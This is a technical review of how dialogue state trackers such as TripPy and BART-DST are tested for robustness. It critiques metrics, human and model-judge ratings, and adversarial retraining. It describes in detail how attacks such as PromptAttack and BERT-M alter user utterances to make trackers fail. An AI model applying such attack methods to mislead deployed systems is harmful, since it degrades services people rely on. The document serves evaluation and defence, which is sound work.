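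Cho and colleagues built CheckDST, a set of tests for comparing trackers, partly because a single accuracy score leaves out a lot. They trained five trackers on MultiWOZ 2.3 and tested them on LAUG's paraphrases and disfluencies, and on conversations with scrambled names. Two of the trackers, TripPy and ConvBERT-DG, are classification models, which pick a label or mark the words to copy. ConvBERT-DG is TripPy with a version of BERT trained further on open-domain conversations. The other three are generation models, which write the belief state as text, as SimpleTOD does.

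| Tracker | Type | Joint goal accuracy, original | Consistent, paraphrases | Consistent, disfluency | Consistent, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | Classification | 62.3% | 36.2% | 27.7% | 16.5% |
| ConvBERT-DG | Classification | 62.0% | 35.9% | 29.5% | 16.2% |
| BART-DST | Generation | 52.5% | 43.0% | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| SOLOIST | Generation | 54.8% | 44.5% | 38.5% | 10.7% |
| MUPPET-DST | Generation | 54.9% | 45.4% | 39.1% | 7.8% |

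BART-DST stayed correct on 82% of the turns it had right before paraphrasing, while TripPy stayed correct on 58%. The scores are medians over five training runs, and both trackers' standard errors on this test are at most 0.8 points, so variation between training runs doesn't explain BART-DST's lead. The classification models do better with scrambled names, because copying an unfamiliar name is easier than writing it out.

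Both classification models share TripPy's design, and all three generation models start from BART, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of each type. The results might not hold for a classification model with a different design.

Cho and colleagues also tested the same trackers at different stages of training. Joint goal accuracy kept rising over ten passes through the data, but robustness mostly stopped improving early and sometimes got worse. For each model, they inspected 100 turns with scrambled names that an early version had handled correctly and the final version got wrong. For the classification models, the final version had left the slot empty in over 80% of these cases. After one pass, TripPy could copy the made-up restaurant name "osdi jkal", but the version with the best accuracy recorded no restaurant. BART-DST sometimes shortened the name to "osjkal" instead. Researchers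 normally keep the version with the best validation accuracy, so the tracker they publish may be less robust than an earlier version they discarded.

### How the formula changed the gap

*Know Thy Strengths* first appeared in 2021, and the figures above come from a later revision. A workshop version, *CheckDST* (Cho, Sankar and colleagues, 2022), divided the number of turns that were right both times by the number that were right at least once. On that measure, TripPy scored 55.2% on paraphrases and BART-DST 79.8%, a gap of almost 25 points compared with 7 in the revision. The older formula measures stability more narrowly because it removes the advantage TripPy gets from its higher starting accuracy, which the newer formula includes in the score.

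An example in the revision still uses the old formula. It gives 75% as the highest possible consistent joint goal accuracy for a tracker that scores 80% before a change and 60% after, but under the new definition the limit is 60%.

The formula can't explain every difference between the versions. On scrambled names, TripPy scores 3.3% and BART-DST 19.8% in the workshop version, but TripPy leads 16.5% to 9.8% in the revision. Dividing by fewer turns can only raise a score, so TripPy's 3.3% and 16.5% can't come from the same predictions scored against the same labels.

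BART-DST's accuracy on the original conversations also fell from 61.1% to 52.5% between the versions. This may be partly because the researchers changed how they treated slots marked "does not care". In the revision, they score those slots for generation models as they do for classification models, and they note that leaving them out would raise the scores by more than five points.

### Which type of tracker is more robust?

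Dong and colleagues prepared their attack on TripPy because, they write, classification models perform better and are more robust than generation models. They cite LAUG, in which Liu and colleagues do draw that conclusion. But CheckDST's results suggest that generation models are more robust to paraphrases and disfluency.

The LAUG study tests models that label dialogue acts and scores them with F1, which gives partial credit, while CheckDST scores whole belief states. The classification models in the LAUG study also tag words in the sentence but, unlike TripPy, do not copy values from system offers or other slots.

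Liu and colleagues' own MultiWOZ results are more mixed than their conclusion. The table shows how many F1 points BERT, a classification model, and GPT-2, a generation model, lost on each altered test set:

| Test set | BERT, points lost | GPT-2, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Paraphrases | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Speech recognition | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Disfluency | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.9 |

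GPT-2 lost slightly more on average only because of the word edits. On paraphrases, both generation models in the study lost less than all three classification models, which agrees with CheckDST. But the classification models lost less on paraphrases of Frames, a dataset with about an eighth as many training conversations, so the generation models' advantage may depend on having enough training data.

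### The same test with opposite results

A harder conflict remains, because Dong and colleagues also tested trackers on LAUG's paraphrases and disfluencies, and TripPy came out well ahead of SimpleTOD. The CheckDST figures convert to the same scale, since the share of initially correct turns lost is one minus consistent joint goal accuracy divided by original accuracy:

| Altered test set | Study | TripPy, correct turns lost | Generation model, correct turns lost |
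|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Dong and colleagues | 5.6% | 19.3% (SimpleTOD) |
| Paraphrases | Cho and colleagues | 42% | 18% (BART-DST) |
| Disfluency | Dong and colleagues | 9.3% | 36.6% (SimpleTOD) |
| Disfluency | Cho and colleagues | 56% | 30% (BART-DST) |

The generation models lose similar shares in both studies, but TripPy's losses are six or seven times as high in CheckDST. Every row uses the same measure, so the measure can't explain this. The difference between SimpleTOD and BART-DST is not a good explanation either, because the workshop version of CheckDST included SimpleTOD, which scored 84.6% on paraphrases to TripPy's 55.2%.

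One possible cause is how much of the conversation each study altered. Dong and colleagues define their attack as changing only the current utterance. If CheckDST alters every user turn, TripPy's errors would accumulate, because it keeps old values until it finds new ones. BART-DST rereads the whole conversation, so it can recover. If each altered utterance had a 5.6% chance of causing a lasting error, an average of 20% of turns in a seven-turn conversation would be wrong. That would explain a good part of the gap between 5.6% and 42%, but not all.

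Misspellings could account for some of the rest. According to *Official repo for CheckDST from Know Thy Strengths*, some text and labels in LAUG's conversations contain typos, so the researchers scored against the original MultiWOZ 2.3 labels instead. TripPy would copy a misspelled name exactly and get the turn wrong, whereas a generation model might write the usual spelling. Cho and colleagues say that copying makes TripPy vulnerable to simple typos. They kept its built-in list of corrections, but it covers only typos from the training set.

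Running TripPy on LAUG's paraphrases twice, once with only the latest utterance altered and once with all of them altered, would show how much the accumulation matters. Counting the errors in which TripPy copied a misspelling would test the other explanation. Until those tests are done, developers choosing between these designs should test both on the kind of conversation their service will handle, rather than rely on either ranking.

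### Checking a published comparison

Label cleaning is the first thing to check when comparing trackers. The clean-up rules and the treatment of "does not care" can each change a score by more than five points, which is more than many attacks do. If a tracker's score on the original test set doesn't match other published scores for the same dataset version, the rules probably differ, and comparing its score after an attack with somebody else's is pointless.

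The score also depends on which turns the attack changes. The back-translation test by Li and colleagues did not alter any turn where the user adds nothing to the belief state, which shrank the measured drop. PromptAttack's empty-state prompt left about 4% of utterances unchanged. If those were spread evenly, its success rate on TripPy among the changed utterances would be 19.0% instead of 18.2%. The difference is small here but would be large for a generator that often returns utterances unchanged.

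Repeated runs also matter, because training a tracker, tuning a prompt and choosing which words to blank out all involve chance. Cho and colleagues repeated the training five times, while Dong and colleagues report a single figure for each attack. For PromptAttack, the tuning most needs repeating, because it could have caused the odd SimpleTOD result.

Repeated runs use the same sample of test conversations, so they don't show how much the results depend on that sample. If turns were independent, the standard error of TripPy's 9.3-point fall would be about 0.4 points. Errors persist from turn to turn, so the true figure is higher. A tester can estimate it by resampling whole conversations with replacement about a thousand times and recalculating the fall each time. The 9.3-point fall would almost certainly still be distinguishable from zero. The 1.3-point difference between the two continuous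 prompts on TripPy might not be, and testers would also need several tuning runs to conclude that one prompt is better.

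## Checking that the utterances are fluent and mean the same

A changed utterance is a fair test only if a person would still understand it as the same request. Dong and colleagues check this with two automatic measures, perturbation ratio and perplexity, and with ratings from three human judges. The automatic measures are easy to calculate, but they make PromptAttack look better than the judges' ratings do.

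### Counting the changed words

If an utterance has $n$ tokens and the attack replaces $k$ of them, the perturbation ratio is

$$\text{perturbation ratio} = \frac{k}{n}.$$

"Can you give me the address of the adc theatre please?" has eleven words. Replacing "address" with "name" changes one of them, so the ratio is 1/11, or 9.1%.

The ratio counts every changed word equally, although Dong and colleagues take a lower ratio as a sign that more of the meaning survives. Changing "cheap" to "expensive" in "I am looking for a cheap restaurant" gives a ratio of 14.3% but reverses the request. LAUG's paraphrases change 74.4% of the words, but the annotators who checked them judged that nearly all the paraphrases still make the same request.

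The ratio also fits some methods badly. It suits attacks that swap one word for another, but disfluency mostly adds words. Dong and colleagues took their figures for paraphrases and disfluency from the LAUG paper, which used a different version of MultiWOZ, so their comparison of ratios is only approximate.

### Measuring fluency with GPT-2

Perplexity is based on how well a language model can predict each token from the ones before it. For an utterance with tokens $t_1$ to $t_m$, it is

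$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $P$ is the probability that GPT-2 gives the token. Suppose an utterance has four tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0001, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0001, which is 10. A model that had to guess among ten equally likely words every time would have the same perplexity.

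Suppose the attack replaces the last token with one that is a thousand times less likely. The perplexity rises from 10 to 56. In a sixteen-token utterance that also started at 10, the same replacement would raise it only to about 15, so a single absurd word is easy to miss in a long sentence.

Dong and colleagues report these figures. The human ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the PromptAttack rows are for the empty-state prompt.

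| Utterances | Tokens changed | Perplexity | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 173.7 | – | 4.8 |
| PromptAttack, light edits | 7.7% | 169.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| PromptAttack, heavy edits | 28.1% | 177.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| BERT-M | 28.1% | 221.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| LAUG disfluency | 30.4% | 270.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| LAUG paraphrases | 74.4% | 352.4 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| LAUG word edits | 13.1% | 773.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

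Perplexity ranks several methods in the wrong order. The paraphrases have twice the perplexity of PromptAttack's heavy edits, yet people rated the paraphrases' grammar 4.8, as high as the originals, and the heavy edits' 3.8. The word edits rank last on both measures. Without them, the rank correlation between perplexity and grammar is 0.03, so perplexity was almost no help in ranking the other six.

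The lightly edited utterances even have a lower perplexity than the users' originals. With the loss-maximizing prompt, this happened at four of the five perturbation ratios, including one where BERT replaced 3.5 words on average. This is probably because BERT fills blanks with common words, and GPT-2 assigns common words a high probability. Users often choose words that are less predictable but just as correct.

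### Why perplexity fails on short requests

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, ran GPT-2 on sentences from good Wikipedia articles. Since the writing was sound throughout, a reliable measure of quality should have given fairly steady scores. Instead, the average was 412 and the standard deviation 3,546. Three causes stood out:

- **Length.** Texts shorter than about 25 tokens had widely scattered scores, and longer texts scored lower. "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" had a perplexity of 187.9 by itself. The sentence before it scored 77.3, and the two together scored 60.6, lower than either alone.
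- **Repetition.** Repeating the last ten tokens of each text three times cut the average from 412 to 14, although it made the text worse.
- **Punctuation.** In a separate comparison, deleting only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.

Length is a serious problem here because 91% of the user utterances that Dong and colleagues analyzed have fewer than 25 tokens. Punctuation could matter too, since two generators' scores can differ just because one ends its sentences with a full stop and the other doesn't. A few extreme utterances can also dominate an average, so the gap between 169.0 and 173.7 may mean nothing. Medians and the change in perplexity for each utterance would be more informative.

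*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) tries to correct for repetition by squaring the share of two-word sequences that are distinct and dividing the result by the logarithm of the perplexity. This may help with long explanations, but a booking request rarely repeats a pair of words. All ten pairs in the adc theatre request are distinct, so the numerator is 1 and the score depends on perplexity alone. The measure would therefore rank requests like this one in the same order as perplexity does.

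### More errors, less of the original meaning

Dong and colleagues varied how many words PromptAttack could change. These are the results on TripPy for the empty-state prompt:

| Tokens changed | Words changed, on average | Attack success rate | Joint goal accuracy | Meaning, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 1.0 | 4.9% | 58.9% | 4.3 |
| 10.2% | 1.5 | 6.2% | 58.1% | no ratings |
| 15.2% | 2.3 | 9.7% | 56.4% | no ratings |
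| 22.6% | 3.5 | 14.4% | 54.0% | no ratings |
| 28.1% | 4.4 | 18.2% | 52.0% | 3.3 |

The success rate is close to four percentage points per changed word throughout. PromptAttack gets its higher success rates mainly by changing more words, and each changed word may damage the request.

This undermines the claim that PromptAttack has the best success rate "while maintaining good fluency and a low perturbation ratio". No single setting gives both, because the best success rate comes from changing about four words and the good ratings from changing one. With one changed word, PromptAttack fools TripPy about as often as LAUG's paraphrases do (4.9% against 5.6%).

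BERT-M had to change about four words to reach a 5.0% success rate on TripPy, and its utterances scored only 2.8 for preserving meaning, so PromptAttack may do the same damage with milder edits. Running BERT-M with one changed word would settle this, but Dong and colleagues don't report that test.

How many of the successes are valid? Morris and colleagues suggest that a changed text preserves meaning if its average rating is at least 4 out of 5. Dong and colleagues give only the average over all 50 sentences, not the share that reached 4, but the average limits what that share can be:

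- **Heavy edits.** An average of 3.3 is possible with no sentence at 4 or above. It is also possible with about 77% of them at exactly 4 and the rest at 1. The valid success rate is therefore somewhere between 0% and 14%.
- **Light edits.** With three judges, the highest average below 4 is 3.67. If every sentence that passed scored 5 and every other sentence scored 3.67, about 47% would have passed. At the other extreme, all of them passed. The valid success rate is between 2.3% and 4.9%.

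The two ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the published ratings which setting finds more genuine tracker errors. The individual ratings would be enough to tell, without collecting any more.

### What the three judges rated

Dong and colleagues describe a shuffled set of 150 sentences made up of 50 originals, 50 light edits and 50 heavy edits. Every edited sentence had fooled the tracker. Three judges rated how grammatical each sentence was and how well it preserved the original's meaning.

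Rating only successful attacks was the right way to judge the attack, because an edit that destroys the request is also more likely to cause an "error". One such edit removed "leaves" from "a train that leaves leicester". Rating all the edited utterances would have hidden such cases among harmless ones.

The table of results includes ratings for all four baselines, but none of the 150 sentences described came from a baseline. Dong and colleagues don't explain how many baseline sentences the judges saw, whether those sentences had also fooled the tracker, or whether the same people rated them, so the baseline ratings are weak evidence that PromptAttack preserves meaning better than other methods.

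The judges also rated only one of the three versions of PromptAttack, leaving out the loss-maximizing prompt and the discrete version. The discrete version, the only true black-box attack on TripPy, has no published perplexity either.

Dong and colleagues don't report how much the judges agreed. With 50 sentences in each group, a fall from 4.3 to 3.3 is probably real. If scores for individual sentences had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each average would be about 0.14. A difference of 0.1, like the one between the grammar scores of the light edits and BERT-M, would be too small to interpret.

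### Two verdicts on the same kind of paraphrase

When Liu and colleagues built LAUG, they had annotators check 1,000 utterances from each method. The results look nothing like the ratings that Dong and colleagues report:

| LAUG method | Utterance acceptable (Liu and colleagues) | Label correct (Liu and colleagues) | Meaning, out of 5 (Dong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 95.2% | 97.0% | 2.5 |
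| Paraphrases | 97.1% | 97.7% | 2.6 |
| Disfluency | 98.8% | 99.2% | 4.3 |

For word edits, part of the difference comes from the instructions. Liu and colleagues told annotators to accept changed slot values as long as the slot stayed the same, because their version of the method replaces values on purpose. For paraphrases and disfluency, their annotators had to check that the meaning and the dialogue act were unchanged. Dong and colleagues asked for nearly the same check, so the difference in paraphrase scores is harder to explain.

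LAUG's annotators answered true or false, while the later judges used a five-point scale. SC-GPT works only from the dialogue act, so it can drop anything else the user said. Suppose a user says, "It's my mother's birthday, so I'd like an expensive restaurant," and the paraphrase is "I'm looking for an expensive restaurant." An annotator checking only the request could mark this true, but a judge grading how much of the sentence the paraphrase kept might give it a 3.

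Judges may also need to see the earlier turns of the dialogue. If a paraphrase leaves out "train" because the user has already mentioned trains, a judge who saw only the two sentences would think the request was missing its topic. Dong and colleagues don't mention showing the judges earlier turns.

A third possibility is that the judges rated only paraphrases that had fooled the tracker. Liu and colleagues' annotators found wrong labels in 2.3% of paraphrases, and 5.6% of paraphrases fooled TripPy. If every wrongly labeled paraphrase counted as a success, they would make up about two fifths of all successes, so a generator that is 98% reliable overall can still produce a poor set of successful attacks.

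LAUG's question about the label is more useful for testing a tracker, because losing the mother's birthday doesn't matter if no slot records it. But annotators tend to approve quickly when the question is yes-or-no, and those who can see the expected label may just agree with it.

### When people recheck word substitutions

Earlier studies of text classifiers found similar problems. Morris and colleagues argue that many of these studies were wrong to ask people how "similar" two texts are, because people may give a high score to a pair that differs in only one decisive word. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's outputs averaged 3.28 out of 5, almost the same as PromptAttack's heavy edits, although the judges and texts were different.

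They also tested which of their stricter rules had reduced TextFooler's success rate. On short film reviews, the rate was 10.6% with all the rules in place. It rose only to 11.6% without the grammar check, but to 52.9% without the rule that a new word must be close in meaning to the old one.

The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), had 378 people judge reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks. Participants decided whether each review was positive or negative.

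| | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants chose the expected label | 88.8% | 71.9% |
| Participants suspected a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 60.3% |

People disagreed with the expected label for 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 points of the disagreement. Without ratings of the originals, a reader would have attributed all 28.1% to the attacks.

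Participants chose the expected label for 85.9% of TextFooler's texts but only 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, little better than chance. Like PromptAttack, BAE and CLARE use masked language models. PromptAttack has an advantage over them because it leaves slot values unchanged, whereas a sentiment attack may replace the word that carries the opinion.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether people chose the expected label. However, ratings of how well the meaning was preserved fell as more words changed. A low perturbation ratio can therefore help preserve the overall meaning, but changing a single word may still change which label people choose.

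In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) blanked out words in news articles and classified BERT's 30 most likely replacements for each one by their relation to the original word. On average, only 0.08 of the 30 were synonyms of the word in the sense used. About 29 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of it.

Fillers that aren't synonyms, 29 of every 30, can still be useful for testing a tracker. "Name" is not a synonym of "address", but the user still wants the adc theatre. However, BERT's choice of filler offers almost no protection by itself, so the list of protected words has to be good.

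Automatic filters miss many bad substitutions. Some attacks use a sentence encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a vector, and reject a new sentence if its vector is too far from the original's. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms changed the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. A filter like this could easily accept "arrive after 13:45" in place of "arrive by 13:45".

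Grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee took news texts in which LanguageTool, a widely used checker, found no errors, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then found only 0.97 errors per text. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that LanguageTool flagged 17.7% of altered texts, while people said 40.6% contained new errors.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers tried to change a classifier's answer by replacing words. They succeeded in about half of their attempts and introduced fewer grammatical errors than most automatic attacks. A tester could ask a few people to reword the same requests and judge the machine-made rewordings against theirs.

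### Language models as judges

By 2026, researchers often used language models for this checking. A model can check far more utterances than three people can and take the earlier conversation into account, but its reliability depends on the task.

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between two judges. It is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used a model to check whether altered inputs still meant the same. On 150 examples, the model's kappa with two human annotators was 0.68 and 0.64, about the same as the 0.63 between the annotators themselves.

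Other results are less encouraging. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a judge model's verdicts on grammar and meaning matched people's on 80.9% of 100 items, but a second judge model matched the first on only 73.4%. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judge models gave inconsistent verdicts across rewordings of their instructions, even though people agreed that the rewordings meant the same thing. A tester should therefore settle the judge's instructions before seeing any attack results, and report how much the acceptance rate changes under two or three rewordings.

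Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used two judge models and accepted an edit only if both approved it. The judges saw each pair of texts in random order and weren't told which one was edited or what was supposed to have changed. Even so, agreement between the judges was only poor to moderate. In a pilot they missed real changes to words such as "not" and "never", so Klein checked those with a word list instead. Model readers later found that 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text.

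Judge models can also show that an attack's text is poor. *LBA* (2026) presents a low-query black-box attack on text classifiers and uses GPT-4o to check the results. On short film reviews, LBA had the highest fluency rate of the five attacks compared, at only 38.0%.

Fact checking provides the clearest example of how invalid texts inflate a success rate. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models reword false claims so that an automatic fact checker would no longer reject them. One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010. A reworded version gave the correct year, 2007, the fact checker stopped rejecting it, and the usual measure counted this as a successful attack.

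Cen and colleagues therefore also calculated a stricter success rate, which counts a success only if it still makes the original false claim. For the worst method, which tends to drop or weaken details, the rate fell from 78.40% (294 of 375 claims) to 0.27% (one claim).

They split each claim into small facts and check whether the rewording preserves each one, instead of having a model judge the whole text at once. In a sample of 400 rewordings, people accepted 45%, the full method accepted 52.5%, and a version that judged the text without splitting it accepted 69.5%. This method suits trackers well because a belief state is already split into small facts, so a judge model can check a changed utterance slot by slot.

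Cen and colleagues allow a reworded claim to contain extra facts as long as the original claim is still there. The rule for dialogue state trackers has to be stricter, because a reworded utterance must not add a value. The check must therefore also look for values in slots that should have stayed empty.

### A procedure that counts only accepted utterances

The following procedure combines these precautions. People work out the request themselves, so they can't simply approve a label they have been shown.

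1. **Remove obvious failures.** A program rejects an utterance if a slot value has disappeared, a new value from the slot dictionary has appeared, or a word that gives a value its role, such as "from" or "leaves", has changed. This filter may reject some good utterances, so the tester should report how many it removed.
2. **Mix in controls.** The tester adds original utterances and some with planted errors, such as "arrive after" in place of "arrive by". *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) notes that people often overlook small changes of meaning in otherwise coherent text. Planted errors show how often these annotators do. Every attack in the comparison should contribute utterances to the same shuffled set.
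3. **Ask for the belief state.** Two annotators read the earlier conversation and the changed utterance, without the original, and fill in the slots. They can also mark a slot as unclear. An utterance passes if both arrive at the correct belief state.
4. **Ask about fluency separately.** The annotators then rate whether a customer might plausibly say or type the sentence. An odd sentence with a clear request can still reveal a fault in the tracker, but it shouldn't support a claim that the attack is fluent.
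5. **Recalculate the success rate.** Only accepted utterances count as successes.

With $a_i$ and $b_i$ marking correct answers before and after the attack, as in the previous section, let $v_i$ be 1 if people accept the changed utterance and 0 otherwise. Two rates are useful:

$$\text{valid attack success rate} = \frac{\sum_i a_i(1-b_i)v_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

$$\text{error rate on accepted utterances} = \frac{\sum_i a_i(1-b_i)v_i}{\sum_i a_i v_i}$$

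Suppose a tracker gets 1,000 turns right, then fails on 182 of them after the attack. People accept 100 of those 182 utterances and 700 of the other 818. The ordinary attack success rate is 18.2%. The valid attack success rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, and the error rate on accepted utterances is 100 out of 800, or 12.5%.

The valid attack success rate is better for comparing attacks, because utterances that people reject don't count as successes. A developer who wants to know how well the tracker handles legitimate rewordings needs the error rate on accepted utterances. Measuring that takes more work, since people also have to check utterances that didn't fool the tracker.

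Annotators can often check every successful attack. PromptAttack's best result on TripPy amounts to roughly 820 new errors. If each annotator needs half a minute per utterance, two annotators would need about 14 hours in total. A random sample of 50 would give a standard error of about 7 percentage points if the acceptance rate were 60%, and a sample of 200 would halve it.

For larger tests, a judge model can fill in the slots instead, once the tester has compared its answers with people's on a few hundred utterances. The most important figure is the share of bad utterances the judge accepts, because any of these that the tracker appears to get wrong will be falsely counted as a successful attack. The judge should also be a different model from the tracker under test. If both made the same mistake on a valid utterance, the judge would reject it and the tracker's error would not be counted.

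Testers should repeat the procedure at several perturbation ratios and plot the valid attack success rate against the number of changed words. If the curve flattens or falls after two words, the extra successes at four words come mostly from utterances that no longer express the original request.

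## Retraining the tracker on attack examples

A developer who has found utterances that a tracker gets wrong can add similar ones to its training data and train it again. This is called adversarial training. For a tracker it has four steps:

1. Run the attack on the training conversations. The test conversations stay out of it, because the tracker must not see them before the test.
2. Label each altered utterance with the belief state of the original.
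3. Train the tracker on the original and altered conversations together.
4. Test the new tracker and compare it with the old one.

Invalid utterances do more harm in training than in testing. PromptAttack's "a three some place" wrongly adds only one error to a test result, but training on it with its old label teaches the tracker to record a three-star rating when nobody has mentioned stars. A developer should therefore filter the altered utterances before step 3 as strictly as for a test.

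### Four tests for the new tracker

| Test utterances | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| The original test set | Whether retraining helped or hurt on ordinary requests |
| The old attack's utterances | Whether the new tracker handles the wordings that fooled the old one |
| A new attack on the new tracker | Whether an attacker who adapts can still cause errors |
| Utterances from a different generator | Whether the benefit extends beyond one kind of change |

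Results on the old attack's utterances can overstate how much retraining helped. If the tester saved only the utterances that fooled the old tracker, any new tracker will get some of them right, even one trained on the old tracker's data from a different random start, because its mistakes will be slightly different. Testing such a tracker as well would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

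A new attack has to use the retrained tracker wherever the earlier attack used the original. PromptAttack's discrete version has to get the retrained tracker's predicted slots and build new prompts from them, while the continuous versions have to tune the prompt again using the retrained tracker's loss. A developer can then repeat the cycle of attacking and retraining. Researchers have trained an attacker and a function-calling model alternately in this way.

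### PromptAttack's defense results

Dong and colleagues ran their attack on the MultiWOZ training set, added the resulting examples to the training data and retrained TripPy. They trained for up to ten passes and kept the version with the best accuracy on the validation set. The table gives joint goal accuracy and attack success rates for both trackers.

| Test utterances | Accuracy, original tracker | Accuracy, retrained | Gain in points | Success rate, original tracker | Success rate, retrained |
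|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 61.3% | 67.3% | 6.0 | – | – |
| LAUG word edits | 60.5% | 66.5% | 6.0 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| LAUG paraphrases | 60.3% | 65.9% | 5.6 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| LAUG disfluency | 56.5% | 61.4% | 4.9 | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| BERT-M | 58.9% | 64.5% | 5.6 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| PromptAttack, discrete | 55.8% | 60.0% | 4.2 | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| PromptAttack, loss-maximizing | 53.3% | 58.3% | 5.0 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
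| PromptAttack, empty state | 52.0% | 56.8% | 4.8 | 18.2% | 18.5% |

Retraining raised TripPy's accuracy by 6.0 points on the original test set, or about 440 more correct turns, and by 4.8 points under the strongest attack. A customer who used wordings like those in the attack would be better off with the retrained tracker.

But the retrained tracker is no harder to fool. The strongest attack now lowers its accuracy by 10.5 points instead of 9.3, and the success rate is almost unchanged. If that rate covers only turns the tracker got right before the attack, the attack spoiled about 820 correct predictions before retraining and about 920 afterward. The number rose because the retrained tracker made more correct predictions and the attack spoiled about the same share of them. By the same calculation, consistent joint goal accuracy rose from about 50.1% to 54.8%, but only because the retrained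 tracker was more accurate before the attack.

TripPy improved less on every version of PromptAttack than on LAUG's word edits and paraphrases, even though PromptAttack supplied its new training data. The gains look more like a general benefit of extra training than a defense against a particular attack.

Dong and colleagues don't mention tuning the prompts again for the retrained tracker. They write that they test "how well our adversarial examples perform" on it, which suggests that they reused the old examples instead of creating new ones. If so, the negative result would be stronger than it looks, because an attack tuned for the old tracker worked just as well on the retrained one. An attack tuned for the retrained tracker could do more damage.

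It is unclear whether retraining helped against the discrete attack, because the paper reports two different results for what should be the same test of the original TripPy. The defense results give 55.8% accuracy under attack and an attack success rate of 11.3%, while the main attack results give 53.6% and 16.0%. The attack's 12.6% success rate against the retrained tracker is slightly worse than the original's if 11.3% is correct, but if 16.0% is correct, it is the only real sign of improved robustness in the study.

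Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 2.2 points, or about 160 turns. The defense test may have changed fewer words per utterance. With the loss-maximizing prompt, accuracy was 55.1% when 22.6% of tokens changed and 56.6% when 15.2% did, so 55.8% would be consistent with a setting between those two. Dong and colleagues don't explain the difference, and until they do, the discrete attack isn't evidence either way.

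### Is it better than CoCo's data?

Dong and colleagues compare their 67.3% with 62.6% for TripPy retrained on CoCo's data, a lead of 4.7 points. The CoCo figure comes from a single round of augmentation, with one altered copy of the training data. Li and colleagues also tried larger amounts, scored with TripPy's own label-cleaning rules:

| Training data | Joint goal accuracy, original test set |
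|---|---|
| Original only | 55.0% |
| With one round of CoCo data | 56.0% |
| With two rounds | 56.9% |
| With four rounds | 59.7% |
| With eight rounds | 60.5% |

Under the same rules, the tracker retrained on PromptAttack's utterances scored 60.56%, and the one with eight rounds of CoCo data scored 60.53%. The 0.03-point difference is about two turns in the test set.

Dong and colleagues don't say how many of PromptAttack's utterances they used for training, so it is unclear whether those utterances are more useful than CoCo's. If they added one altered copy of each conversation, that copy achieved what took CoCo eight. If they added the output of all three versions of PromptAttack at several perturbation ratios, they may simply have used more data. They also don't say which versions supplied the utterances.

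### CoCo and LAUG closed more of the gap

Retraining on data from other generators had a different effect. The LAUG row below shows F1 scores for BERT, so only its direction of change can be compared with the other rows.

| Retraining data and model | Original test set, before and after | Altered test set, before and after | Gap in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptAttack, TripPy | 61.3%, 67.3% | 52.0%, 56.8% | 9.3, 10.5 |
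| CoCo, TripPy | 61.3%, 62.6% | 35.5%, 56.2% | 25.8, 6.4 |
| LAUG, BERT (F1) | 93.4, 93.3 | 87.0, 91.1 | 6.5, 2.3 |

Retraining on CoCo or LAUG examples barely changed accuracy on the original test set but removed most of the loss on altered utterances. The CoCo result is for its hardest test set, which has rare slot combinations and values from outside MultiWOZ. Li and colleagues used different outside values in training and testing, so TripPy must have recovered 20.7 points by getting better at handling unseen names, unusual slot combinations, or both, rather than by memorizing new hotel names.

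Liu and colleagues added as many altered utterances as there were original ones, a quarter from each of LAUG's four methods. They then repeated the training with one method left out at a time. The scores are for BERT:

| Altered test set | No altered training data | All four methods | All except the matching method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 91.0 | 92.2 | 90.9 |
| Paraphrases | 88.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 |
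| Speech recognition | 82.4 | 89.9 | 83.5 |
| Disfluency | 86.0 | 92.7 | 85.2 |

Nearly all the improvement on each test set came from training on the kind of change that set contained. A model trained on word edits, paraphrases and misheard words handled disfluency no better than a model trained on none of them. Developers therefore can't expect examples from one generator to prepare a system for every kind of change.

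Adding more altered data of the same kind stopped helping BERT once that data reached about half the size of the original training set, but GPT-2 kept improving up to four times the size.

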